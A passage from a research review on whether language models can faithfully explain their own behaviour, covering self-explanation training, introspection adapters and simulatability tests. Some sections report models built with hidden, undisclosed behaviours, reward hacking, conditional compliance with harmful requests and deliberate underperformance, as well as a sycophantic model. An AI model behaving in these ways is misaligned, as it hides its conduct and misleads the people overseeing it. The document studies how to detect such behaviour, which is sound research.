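Guo and colleagues suspect that the penalty works by keeping most labels true of the model throughout training. To test this, they regenerated the labels at every step and deliberately corrupted some of them. When at least 70% of the labels were true, the model's explanations tracked its current behaviour. When 60% or fewer were true, the explanations matched neither the current model nor the original. But in another experiment, they replaced all the labels with ones measured on a Llama model, whose correct explanations agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time.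 The trained Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than that of either original model, although they were right only 69% of the time. The 70% threshold therefore can't be general, perhaps because the runs with corrupted labels used a higher learning rate (larger adjustments to the weights at each step). Higher learning rates also made the model drift further, yet its explanations matched its current behaviour better than they matched the old labels, and by a wider margin. The researchers present this as evidence against their hypothesis.

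These results bear on the distinction Christiano and colleagues drew between a direct translator and a human simulator. The labels would have rewarded a model for memorising how the old Qwen behaved, but training produced statements tied to the new Qwen's behaviour. When asked what it would say without the hint, a model can simply answer the question again as if the hint were absent, and that answer automatically reflects its current weights. Such a statement is grounded, but it shows only modest self-knowledge, since anyone could get the same information by deleting the hint and asking again.

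One follow-up experiment fits this account. Guo and colleagues trained a model to give particular answers to nonsense questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen", but trained it to explain its behaviour only on real questions. It then explained its behaviour on the nonsense questions correctly 90.5% of the time. Explanations also continued to match the model's behaviour when the researchers mixed in ordinary training data that shifted it, including warm, empathetic conversations of a kind that makes models more likely to agree with users. The company that sorts complaints would want this property so that it could learn when an update changes how its model decides. But each of these models had learned to answer a question about one kind of cue, so the company would have to think to ask about capital letters.

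The researchers also tested whether the same parts of the model affect both its answers and its explanations. They paired multiple-choice questions that contained the same hint, where the hint changed the model's answer to only one question in each pair. They then copied internal activity from one question to the other at many positions and layers, measuring how much each copy shifted the model's answer and how much it shifted the explanation. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the drift penalty, 0.53 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 in the original model.

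Any model that can do both tasks should show some correlation, because the answer and the explanation depend on the same question text. The model trained without the penalty could also do both tasks to some extent, so the rise from 0.53 to 0.89 is better evidence of shared processing than the 0.89 alone. The results are mixed for the answer the model gives when the hint is absent, which is the answer its explanation has to state. The researchers found a correlation when they copied activity in one direction but not in the other, and they can't explain why.

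### From a yes or no to an explanation

A model that can say whether removing a hint would change its answer is useful to someone who already suspects that the hint influenced it. To state a rule, the model has to name the cause without being prompted, which it may not be able to do even if it can answer correctly when asked about the hint.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tested both in two models with eight billion weights. They inserted a random word or a user's opinion into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. For example, a model might judge Jordan kind for staying late to finish a colleague's report, but decide that Jordan wanted the credit if the word "secretly" was added. When they trained Llama 3.1 to answer yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed its answer, the correlation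 between its replies and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for random words and 0.66 for opinions. But when asked to explain its answers freely, the model still tended to write that the inserted word had no effect.

They then used reinforcement learning on the explanations themselves, with the reward

reward = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and the insertion changed the answer, or if neither is the case; otherwise 0.

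The insertion had changed the answer in half of the training cases, so a model that always or never mentioned it would get only half the reward. After this training, the correlation between mentioning an insertion and being influenced by it reached 0.54 for random words in Llama and 0.40 in Qwen3-8B. For opinions, the reported correlations were 0.66 and 0.61. These two figures match the paper's figures for the yes-or-no training to three decimal places, so one pair may be a copying error.

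The reward also has a loophole, because the program that detected mentions looked for forms of the inserted word and would count "the word 'secretly' made no difference" as admitting the word's influence. Cheah and colleagues measured influence once, on the original model, and didn't check how far the trained models had drifted from it. Guo and colleagues' results without a drift penalty make this a serious gap. The experiment is still good evidence that training a model to recognise an influence when asked doesn't make it mention that influence in an explanation.

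Training can also reward an explanation for helping someone predict the model's behaviour. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) does this for the chain of thought. A second model, the simulator, reads the original question and the first model's reasoning and answer, then predicts how the first model would answer an edited version of the question. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

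With planted cues, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", the edited question leaves the cue out. The simulator has to notice when the cue changed the model's answer without raising false alarms, and Hase and Potts combine the two as

score = √(share of swayed answers it detects × share of unswayed answers it clears).

Reasoning would score zero if it always attributed the answer to the cue or never mentioned the cue. Training raised the score by about 35 points. On one dataset of sentence pairs, the simulator detected 12% of answers swayed by the cue before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%.

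In one example, a user told OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that she had eaten the doughnut her husband was saving for the morning. She asked whether it was really a big deal and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her, arguing that a doughnut was a minor matter. After training, it called the act inconsiderate, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and agreed with her anyway. The training rewards the model for admitting that it gives way to users, but isn't meant to stop it from doing so.

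That sentence may now help produce the answer, as a rule stated first can, so it is poor evidence of why the original model agreed with the user. In the rewriting step, the model is also asked to say explicitly that the cue influenced it, so it partly learns a set wording. But it must also have learned something about when the sentence applies, because false alarms stayed rare.

Results were much weaker for general counterfactuals, where another model wrote a closely related question, for instance by changing "most" to "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by about two points. On two of the four datasets, a simulator that saw only the answers improved too, so the gain there came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from its reasoning. On the other two, the advantage of reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and from 1.5 to 3.0. The difference between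 35 points and two makes sense, because a single sentence about a planted cue is all the simulator needs. For a general question, the reasoning has to convey how the model thinks about the subject, which no single sentence can do. A stated rule falls in between, since it is one sentence that has to cover many inputs.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open explanations of their odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. The target explanations came from an investigating model, which ran several counterfactuals on each behaviour and wrote up the likely cause. On planted hints, the largest model, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights, became better at attributing its answers to the hint when the hint had mattered (from 59% to 68% accuracy), but Qwen3-8B didn't improve. On new conversations, the explanations helped weak simulators predict the models' behaviour but misled strong ones.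 The trained models had learned to write like the investigator, proposing specific edits and confidently predicting their effects, but these predictions were often wrong. Some of the errors may come from the targets, because the researchers treated only the outcomes of the investigator's experiments as established truth, not its explanations.

Shorter explanations are easier to check. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, erased each word of an input in turn and computed

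influence of a word = probability of the model's answer with the word − probability of that answer without it.

They then trained two models to name the word that most influenced their answer, and counted an explanation as faithful if erasing that word changed the answer. When the larger model judged whether short social media posts were positive or negative, training raised its share of faithful explanations from 14.0% to 25.5%. The share stayed low mostly because of the one-word format. Erasing one word often isn't enough to change an answer, so even the training targets passed the test only about 30% of the time.

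In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026) compared the words in a question that most affected a model's answer with those that most affected its explanation. They sampled five explanations for each answer and trained two Llama models to prefer the one with the best match over the one with the worst. This improved the match without lowering accuracy, whereas fine-tuning by imitation on the same data improved it much less. A close match is only weak evidence that an explanation is true. For example, "The word 'windy' decided my answer" and "The word 'windy' played no part in my answer" contradict each other, but both depend heavily on the word "windy".

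### How far the training carries

A developer can't measure every edit in advance, so this kind of training is of little use unless it carries over to edits the model wasn't trained on. Karvonen and colleagues report the most encouraging evidence. Their procedure, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and an investigating model looks for surprising replies and tests what causes them. The team used the test results to build about 37,000 yes-or-no questions for Qwen3-8B, with Anthropic's Claude Opus as the investigator, and about 40,000 for the large Qwen3.5, which investigated itself.

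The researchers then tested both models on planted cues, which the training hadn't targeted. The cue had changed the model's answer in half of the test cases. The table gives the share of correct replies, calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates they report. Claude Opus 4.8 had no training on either model and saw only the conversation.

| Model and cue | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
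|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50.0% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, hint on a test question | 50.0% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5, user's opinion | 50.0% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5, hint on a test question | 59.0% | 72.0% | 79.5% |

Both models improved with both kinds of cue, though by very different amounts. Before training, Qwen3-8B nearly always replied that removing the cue would change its answer, while Qwen3.5 nearly always replied that it would not. After training, Qwen3.5 still identified only 11% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its answer. Karvonen and colleagues also report how well each model ranked the cases by likelihood, and Qwen3.5 did considerably better on that measure than its replies suggest. It had learned useful information but still answered yes too rarely.

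The trained models also improved on new conversations from the original source and on transcripts from an automated tool designed to provoke bad behaviour. They performed about as well as Opus on all these sets.

Other kinds of training generalised less. Hase and Potts trained models separately on planted cues and on general counterfactuals, and found no transfer between the two. Their method also worked poorly on dissuading cues, which are meant to steer the model away from an option, such as a fake comment marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% on persuading cues but only from 53% to 57% on dissuading ones. Hase and Potts suspect that models handle negation badly. If so, models may also struggle to report rules such as "does not contain 'lizard'". GPT-3 initially scored below chance on negative rules in Sherburn and colleagues' multiple-choice test.

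Cheah and colleagues found that training Llama on random words gave a correlation of 0.18 on users' opinions, which is small but higher than one would expect if the model had only learned to mention odd adverbs. Training on users' opinions didn't carry over to random words, and Qwen showed neither effect. Doi and colleagues found that learning to name an influential word also helped a model erase or replace such words, but improvements on new classification tasks were reliable only when the model had to name the words. Admoni and colleagues found that gains carried over to other sets of questions but not to another method of measuring which words matter, so their models may have learned to satisfy one measure of influence.

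Models seem to transfer what they learned to new material more easily than to new kinds of edit. So a developer who wants a model to report rules learned from examples should train it on edits to examples rather than rely on practice with hints.

### Self-knowledge or a good guess

A model can learn to predict its own behaviour in three ways. It may learn how language models in general behave, for example that they often defer to a user's opinion. It may learn its own habits from the training labels, as an outsider with the same labels could. Or it may use privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider doesn't have.

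Karvonen and colleagues tried to separate these by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 questions about Qwen's behaviour, and then training both on the same number about Llama's. Each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself, which can be explained without privileged access. Opus did about as well without any of the training data, so the models may have learned little more than a general sense of how language models behave.

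Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models learned to predict whether a model's output would change if its internal activity on one sentence, such as one about Rome, were copied into its processing of another, such as one about Paris. Qwen3-8B was better than the other models at predicting this for Qwen3-8B. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) added a separate observer role to Qwen3.6-27B, which only answers questions about the assistant. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant and can use the same internal states. On tests such as whether the assistant had lied or flattered the user, it scored 0.907 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647.

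This gap probably overstates the value of access. Another outside model, which read only the transcripts and had none of the training, scored 0.828. The two outside models that had the training scored much lower, so they may have learned badly from the data for reasons unrelated to access. The result also gives little evidence about counterfactual training, because the observer reached 0.904 by training on other questions about the assistant's behaviour, before it practised on any counterfactuals. The paper leaves open whether the observer is introspecting or has only built a good model of the assistant, because all the observer's training labels came from visible outputs.

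Guo and colleagues also found that their trained model explained its own behaviour better than another model did. They trained a copy of the original Qwen on the trained model's behaviour, and the copy explained that behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the trained model. This is a demanding comparison because both models started from the same weights, and the result makes it unlikely that the trained model's behaviour had merely become easier to predict.

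The length of the responses the models were asked about may explain part of the disagreement. In Guo and colleagues' multiple-choice task, the answer is a single letter, so a model can work out what it would say without the hint while it writes its explanation. Karvonen and colleagues asked whether an edit would change some feature of a long reply, and the model had to answer with one word, so rerunning the task would have meant working out a long reply without writing any of it. Karvonen and colleagues also trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole model. When Guo and colleagues did this with additions of a similar size, explanations stopped tracking the model's current behaviour. Neither explanation is conclusive. The observer had an advantage with even smaller additions, and Karvonen and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about privileged access even on planted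 hints.

If the length of the behaviour matters, the lizard task is a favourable case, because each label is one word. A model asked whether "horse" in place of "lizard" would change its answer could label the string with "horse" and compare the two labels. To state a rule, it would have to label many strings and find what the ones it labels True share, or read the rule from whatever internal state produces the labels. No experiment has shown that training on single edits teaches a model to do either.

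A model could also do well on this task by guessing if the training data are too uniform. Guo and colleagues' model refused some kinds of request almost regardless of the user's role, so "would not change" was nearly always right. Training on such cases teaches a model to repeat that answer without using information about its own behaviour. Likewise, if nearly every model in training labels strings by the word "lizard", the reply that "horse" would change the answer is nearly always right. Even with measured labels, the developer therefore needs plenty of models that follow a less obvious rule.

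## Reporting a rule when the examples are no longer in view

In the lizard task, the four labelled strings are still in the prompt when the model states its rule, so a correct answer may come from rereading them. Deleting the strings wouldn't help, because a model that picked up the rule from the prompt would lose the rule too. Fine-tuning avoids this problem by training the rule into the model's weights. A researcher can then ask for the rule in a new conversation that contains none of the training examples, where the model has nothing to reread and no earlier answers of its own to justify.

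A model can still guess the rule. Most people like high ceilings, so a model fine-tuned to prefer homes with high ceilings could describe that preference correctly from general knowledge. Researchers therefore use random rules, which a model can't guess from common sense, and put the same questions to a model that hasn't been fine-tuned on them. The second model's score shows how well a model can do by guessing.

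### Facts and traits that no example spelled out

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances and directions between known cities and unnamed ones with labels like "City 50337". None of the examples gave the unnamed city's real name, and every known city in the examples was at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. When later asked for the real name, the models gave the right one (Paris, for instance) 56% of the time.

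Another of their tasks is closer to stating a rule. The model learned 19 arithmetic functions, each with a meaningless name such as "rkadzu", from examples that each gave one input and its output. It could then write correct definitions for most of the simple ones, such as x + 14, but struggled with functions that both multiply and add. To measure guessing, the researchers checked how often the model gave the same definition when asked about a different name. A model that had learned all 19 definitions but not which name each belonged to would score 1 in 19.

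A fine-tuned model might still infer the rule afresh when asked, by recalling some of its training examples. Treutlein and colleagues consider this unlikely, because GPT-3.5 did worse on all five tasks with up to 200 of the examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning, and essentially failed on three. A model that can't work out the rule from examples in front of it probably can't do so from remembered ones. The argument is weaker for the functions, where examples in the prompt did help, and for current models, which are much better at inferring rules and can reason in writing before they answer.

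Betley and colleagues (2025) used the same method on a model's own character. They fine-tuned models to always pick the risky option, or always the safe one, without labelling either. The models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking or cautious. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated several of these experiments on Google's Gemma 3 12B to find out what the training changes. They trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. The adapter shifted the model's internal activity in nearly the same direction whatever the text, even in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In the model trained to play safe, that direction was associated with words such as "cautious" and "lowering". Adding a single fixed vector to the original model worked about as well as fine-tuning it. *Minimal and Mechanistic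 Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports the same for other behaviours, including writing insecure code.

This explains how a model can report a trait in a conversation that contains no examples of it. The shift towards caution is still present in that conversation, and it affects the model's self-description as well as its choices. Such a report is grounded, but it depends on the model already having a concept that fits the behaviour. Conditional behaviour was harder to report. When Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only if the prompt contained a trigger, the model followed this condition almost perfectly on new prompts but was worse than the untrained model at reporting that it had a trigger. Betley and colleagues had got better results on this task with other models. The failure matters for stated rules because "contains an animal word" is also a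 condition. A model that reported only a general tendency to answer True would have left out the rule.

### Random preferences, reported as numbers

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report something much more detailed than a taste for risk. They used 100 characters who each choose between things of one kind, such as Macbeth between condos and Thor between refrigerators. Each option has five attributes, and each character has a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute. The character picks the option with the higher value:

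value = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅,

where each w is a weight and each a is an attribute rescaled to a common range. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for size and 20 for ceiling height, and ignore the other three attributes. One condo scores 0.9 for size and 0.8 for ceilings, and another scores 0.4 and 0.3. The first is worth −54 + 16 = −38 and the second −24 + 6 = −18, so Macbeth takes the smaller condo with the lower ceilings.

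The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices, 50 per character, none of which mentioned the weights. They then had each model make 50 new choices per character and estimated the weights it was using. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, they asked each model ten times per character how heavily it was weighting each attribute, and averaged its answers.

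Next, they fine-tuned the models on correct reports for 50 of the characters, with one example each, and tested them on the other 50. They then swapped the two halves and averaged the results. The table shows the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Whose weights, and who reports them | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
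|---|---|---|
| Trained-in weights, reported by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained-in weights, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained-in weights, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights for new characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weights for new characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' scores are close to zero, so guessing explains very little of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights before the training on reports and about 55% afterwards. The highest correlation found for people on this kind of task is about 0.80. It is striking that 50 examples were enough to improve the models' reports, since those examples can hardly have taught the models much about the preferences of characters that weren't in them.

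The last two rows are evidence that the improvement carried over to preferences the researchers hadn't instilled. They are weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because here common sense could also explain why the reports are accurate. If a model picks breakfast cereals for Jean Valjean according to what people usually want, it can describe its choices fairly well by guessing what people usually want. The training may have taught the models to base their reports on the same assumptions as their choices. That would make the reports more faithful, which is useful, but the reports wouldn't have to draw on the process that produced the choices.

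Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the intended weights, not the weights the models had learned. They did this so that the models couldn't succeed by learning to report their departures from the random weights, which probably reflect common sense. But a model that recited the intended weights perfectly would still have scored 0.84 or 0.87, well above what the trained models achieved. The correlations therefore don't show whether a model reports what it does or what its training examples were meant to teach it. Finding out would require examining the attributes on which the learned and intended weights differ.

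Even if the reports matched the choices perfectly, we wouldn't know where the reports came from. Fine-tuning might change how the model chooses condos and separately store the information that Macbeth dislikes large ones. The report would then be faithful but not grounded, because a later change to the choices would not change the stored description. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are sceptical of most claims that models can introspect. They credit the experiment with strong controls against inference from the prompt but raise the same objection.

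### Games and table lookups

In the condo task, the question lists the five attributes and the model only has to supply numbers. Ryd (2026), in *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, instead asked models to describe whole procedures. He fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to sort lists of numbers, solve chess puzzles, play an invented board game and look up colours in tables, all without writing out any reasoning.

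The model can hardly solve the table task without subtracting. One table in the prompt gives a number for each Greek letter, and another gives a colour for each number. If alpha is 9 and beta is 4, the answer for that pair is the colour listed for their difference, 5. The instructions never mention subtraction, and the tables change with every example, so the model can't memorise the answers. If a model gets the colours right but can't report the subtraction, it probably isn't solving the task in some other way.

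Both models improved at all the tasks, but except in sorting, they couldn't give correct reasons for their answers and made up false ones. In the board game, a piece can capture only from a "hot" square, and the hot squares form a checkerboard pattern. In one explanation, a model claimed that the square between the two pieces had to be hot. The models could often say that they sorted numbers in increasing order, though they sometimes described sorting by length and then alphabetically. But increasing order is the obvious guess, and when a model justified a particular answer, it could see the sorted list.

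A variant of the table task shows how easily guessing can be mistaken for self-knowledge. When the hidden step was addition instead of subtraction, the trained model stated the rule correctly a substantial fraction of the time. Ryd later found that the model had guessed addition about as often before any training.

He also let the models reason in writing while they learned the board game by reinforcement learning. Both learned to play, but much of their reasoning was incoherent and neither could state the rules. Llama began to invent rules, while gpt-oss-20b kept replying that it didn't know the rules. A user learns nothing from that reply about how the model plays, but it is less misleading than an invented rule.

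One reader objected in the comments that both models were small and not trained to reason, and expected reasoning models to do much better. Ryd replied that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, and the reader conceded the point. Size remains a fair objection, since both models are far smaller than the leading ones.

A more serious problem, which Ryd raises himself, is that the training was narrow. His models did notably worse on slight variations of their tasks, such as inserting a new number into a sorted list, so they may not have learned a general rule to state. Long training on chess moves also damaged their ability to explain anything about chess, and they lost that ability completely unless some ordinary instruction data was mixed in. A model in that state would fail to describe its reasoning even if it had full access to it. More training might have helped in the other tasks, since *Identifying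 Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) found that accurate reports of trained-in preferences can emerge much later than the preferences themselves.

Another reader suggested why models can report a taste for risk but not a table lookup. A model that learns to choose risky options can treat this as a sign of the kind of character it is playing, because many texts describe risk-takers. Hardly any text describes someone who converts Greek letters into numbers and subtracts them, so the model may learn the subtraction as a habit its character doesn't know about. This fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that fine-tuning often strengthens a concept the model already has. The suggestion doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 could define x + 14, unless arithmetic functions are familiar enough that the model already has concepts for them too.

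### One adapter for many models

Ryd's models had no practice in describing what they had learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) provided that practice. They made nearly 700 fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B in eight categories, most with a single known behaviour, such as downplaying fire risks, always choosing the cheapest home, or answering mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. They then trained one adapter to work with all the copies in the training set, keeping each copy's weights fixed. The adapter learned by imitation to make each copy describe its behaviour when asked a general question about its habits.

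A human simulator would do badly at this, because different copies need different answers to similar questions. In a second stage, a judge rated the adapter's descriptions of further copies on a scale of 1 to 10, and training made accurate descriptions more likely and invented ones less likely.

The training targets describe the behaviour that the researchers meant to implant in each copy of the model. In one category, some copies never displayed the intended behaviour when tested, so the training rewarded them for falsely reporting that they had it. The researchers kept these copies because leaving them out made little difference to the results.

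The adapter was then tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models unlike any in its training. These models have hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and were also trained not to disclose them. An AI investigator questions each model and gets ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that examines a model's internal workings. The lead is modest, but the adapter takes little compute to apply once it has been trained.

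Another test used a model that exploits flaws in the program that scores its responses during reinforcement learning. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of its 52 implanted behaviours, compared with two without it. The model never reported the aim behind them, which was to score well with that program. In nine models trained to comply with harmful requests written in code, a procedure that combined many of the adapter's replies identified the compliance 57.8% of the time, but the replies didn't mention the code. The researchers also tried the adapter on two models that deliberately underperform. It produced reports of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of replies, compared with 15.8% for similar models without that behaviour, but these usually described the wrong kind, involving passwords like those in the adapter's training data.

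All of these reports are partly right, but they often leave out the condition or the purpose. A user who hears that a model complies with harmful requests has learned something important, but also needs to know the condition to predict which requests it will comply with. Anyone who wants a rule for labelling strings needs the condition too.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested an adapter of this kind on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if at least one of the five replies described the model's hidden behaviour. The success rate was 100% for a model that inserts French phrases into its replies and 0% for one that switches to French entirely. Where the adapter failed completely, at least 99% of its replies confidently described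 some other behaviour. It also reported hidden behaviours for a model that had none.

They also changed only the settings used to fine-tune the model that inserts French phrases, and the adapter's success rate fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. If the models behave alike, a faithful report should not depend on those settings. The adapter seems to respond to the particular way training changed the weights, and only some of these changes resemble those it was trained on. Kutsyk and Zieliński were promoting a rival method, but Shenoy and colleagues also found many false positives, especially on the original model, where the adapter tends to report behaviours from its training set.

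The rival method trains a separate adapter for each model, using that model's fine-tuning data. It averaged 66% across the eight models, compared with 39% for the shared adapter, and roughly halved the share of replies that invented a behaviour. To check that the method wasn't just summarising the data, Kutsyk and Zieliński applied it at five points during the training of the model that switches to French. The success rate was at most 8% while the model had barely learned to switch, and above 50% once it had. The method could have summarised the data at any of these points, so this is good evidence that the reports depended on what the model had learned.

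Shenoy and colleagues think that their adapter brings out an ability the model already has. On Qwen3-14B, a minimal adapter in a single layer performed 69% as well as the full one, and an adapter that small has little capacity to add a new ability. With the adapter, accuracy on new behaviours of familiar kinds rose from 37.7% in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% in one with 14 billion, but without it accuracy stayed below 10% at every size. Poor reports from a model without this training, like those in Ryd's study, are therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information. Training on seven categories of behaviour instead of one also raised accuracy on familiar kinds, from 20.5% to 64.4%, but the smaller model reached only about 10% on AuditBench.

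### Rules in weights and rules in context

Fine-tuning stores a rule in the weights, while examples in a prompt produce only temporary activations. The experiments in fresh conversations therefore can't be repeated with rules a model infers from a prompt, and their success doesn't show that a model can report those rules.

The difference also affects how easily a model could use the rule when reporting it. If fine-tuning shifts the model's activity in the same direction everywhere, the shift is present when someone asks the model about itself. The signals for an in-context task tend to appear only where the model is about to answer, and a question about the rule comes elsewhere in the text. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) show how limiting this can be. They arranged unrelated words on an invisible grid and gave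 four open models long sequences in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. The models' internal representations came to mirror the grid, and they could continue the sequence. But when the sequence was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply, it often failed, even though its representation of the grid was just as good.

The models also had trouble using the grid for a new task. Lepori and colleagues gave them examples of a simple rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked them to apply it to a new case. On the smaller grid, the models got about 40% right, while some got more than 75% right when the prompt spelled out each word's position. Leading reasoning models had some success by working in writing, but were still unreliable. Stating a rule also requires a model to use what it learned from the prompt in a new way, so it may be difficult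 for the same reason. However, the experiment doesn't test this directly, and a random grid of words is much stranger to learn than a rule like "contains an animal word".

Fine-tuning a model on the examples and asking the fine-tuned copy for the rule doesn't solve the problem either, because the copy may have learned a different rule from the one the original follows when it sees the examples in a prompt. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) taught models artificial languages both by fine-tuning and in context, and found that fine-tuning gave better results on strings from the language itself. Different models performed similarly after fine-tuning but varied widely when they learned in context.

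It is mostly the method that carries over. Random rules and untrained baselines are as useful for prompts as for fine-tuning, and so is training in which similar questions have different right answers. The adapter's inventions also suggest that the training should include models that have no special rule, so that saying so is sometimes the right answer. A general skill of putting internal states into words might carry over too. The improvement on new characters in the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues hints at this, but those characters' preferences were also in the weights.

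Fine-tuning copies of a model to follow different rules on the same four strings wouldn't answer the question either, because success would show only that a copy can report the preference fine-tuning put in its weights. To test whether a model can report what the examples added, a researcher would have to alter the activations the examples produce and check whether the stated rule changes with the labels.

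## Tests that tell a genuine report from a rationalization

Altering a model's activations requires access to its weights and some idea of which ones to alter. Easier tests need only the model's answers, but they rule out fewer explanations. If a stated rule helps people predict the model, it is faithful to some degree, though it may still be a lucky guess. If the model also describes itself better than an outside model can, it is less likely to be guessing from public evidence. Finding out whether the statement and the behaviour come from the same process requires inspecting the model's internals or intervening on it.

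### Predicting the model from its statement

If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this expectation into a measure. A reader sees a question with the model's answer and explanation, then infers how the model would answer related questions. The reader skips any question that the explanation doesn't settle. The score is

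precision = (inferred answers that match the model's) ÷ (all inferred answers).

A companion score, generality, measures how widely an explanation applies. "All birds can fly" covers many questions, while "eagles can fly because they are eagles" covers almost none. Explanations from GPT-4 and the other models had low precision, and the more plausible ones weren't more precise. Training a model to give explanations that people approve of may therefore do little to make those explanations accurate.

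Precision can be high for a worthless explanation if the model is easy to predict. When a model labels 95% of strings False, a reader who always predicts False is right 95% of the time, whatever rule the model states. Later studies therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, did this with human readers as well as language models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did it for 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using a score called normalized simulatability gain:

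NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If simulators correctly predict 80% of a model's answers without its explanations and 86% with them, the explanations remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 30%. A score of 100% means perfect prediction with the explanations, and a negative score means the explanations make predictions less accurate.

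In a typical case, a model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Five simulator models then predict the first model's answer for another patient who differs in one or two details. The researchers drew 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets on health, business and ethics. They used existing records because invented edits often produce medically implausible patients.

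Explanations from all 18 models helped, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. Some of the remaining error arises because models don't always give the same answer to the same question, and no explanation can fix that inconsistency. For example, Qwen3-32B scored 35.6%, but even a simulator that knew its most likely answer to every question would have scored only 77.8%.

NSG differed widely between topics, at 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it goes straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model swerved into the men. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five simulators to the wrong prediction.

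Explanations of the same answers by a model from another family helped slightly less. Self-explanations scored between 30.2% and 35.9%, depending on the family, and the outside explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 points lower. So a model with no information about how the first model reached its answer could provide roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible account of which details matter, which a fresh inference or a good rationalization also provides. The last tenth may come from introspection or, as Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest in their summary of the work, from things that models learned about themselves in training.

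For a rule learned from a prompt, the simulator should see the labelled examples both with and without the stated rule. Suppose a model in the lizard task labels by animal words. A simulator that sees only the four strings will probably guess "contains 'lizard'", which gets the frozen string right and the horse string wrong. If the model states the animal rule, the simulator gets both right, and the NSG on these two probes is 100%. If the model rereads the strings and answers "lizard", the NSG is zero. A stated rule therefore raises the NSG only if it improves on what the simulator can infer from the examples. A lucky guess can still raise it, because a model that tends to pick out animals when it labels may also do so when it rereads.

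In a harder version of the test, the model itself has to find an edit that would change its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked for edits that change the answer while altering no more than necessary. Suppose a model rates a patient with a blood pressure of 150 as high risk and would switch to low risk at 130. If it says that a pressure of 145 would have changed its rating, it is wrong. Saying 80 would be correct but would tell a doctor very little, because the change is much larger than necessary.

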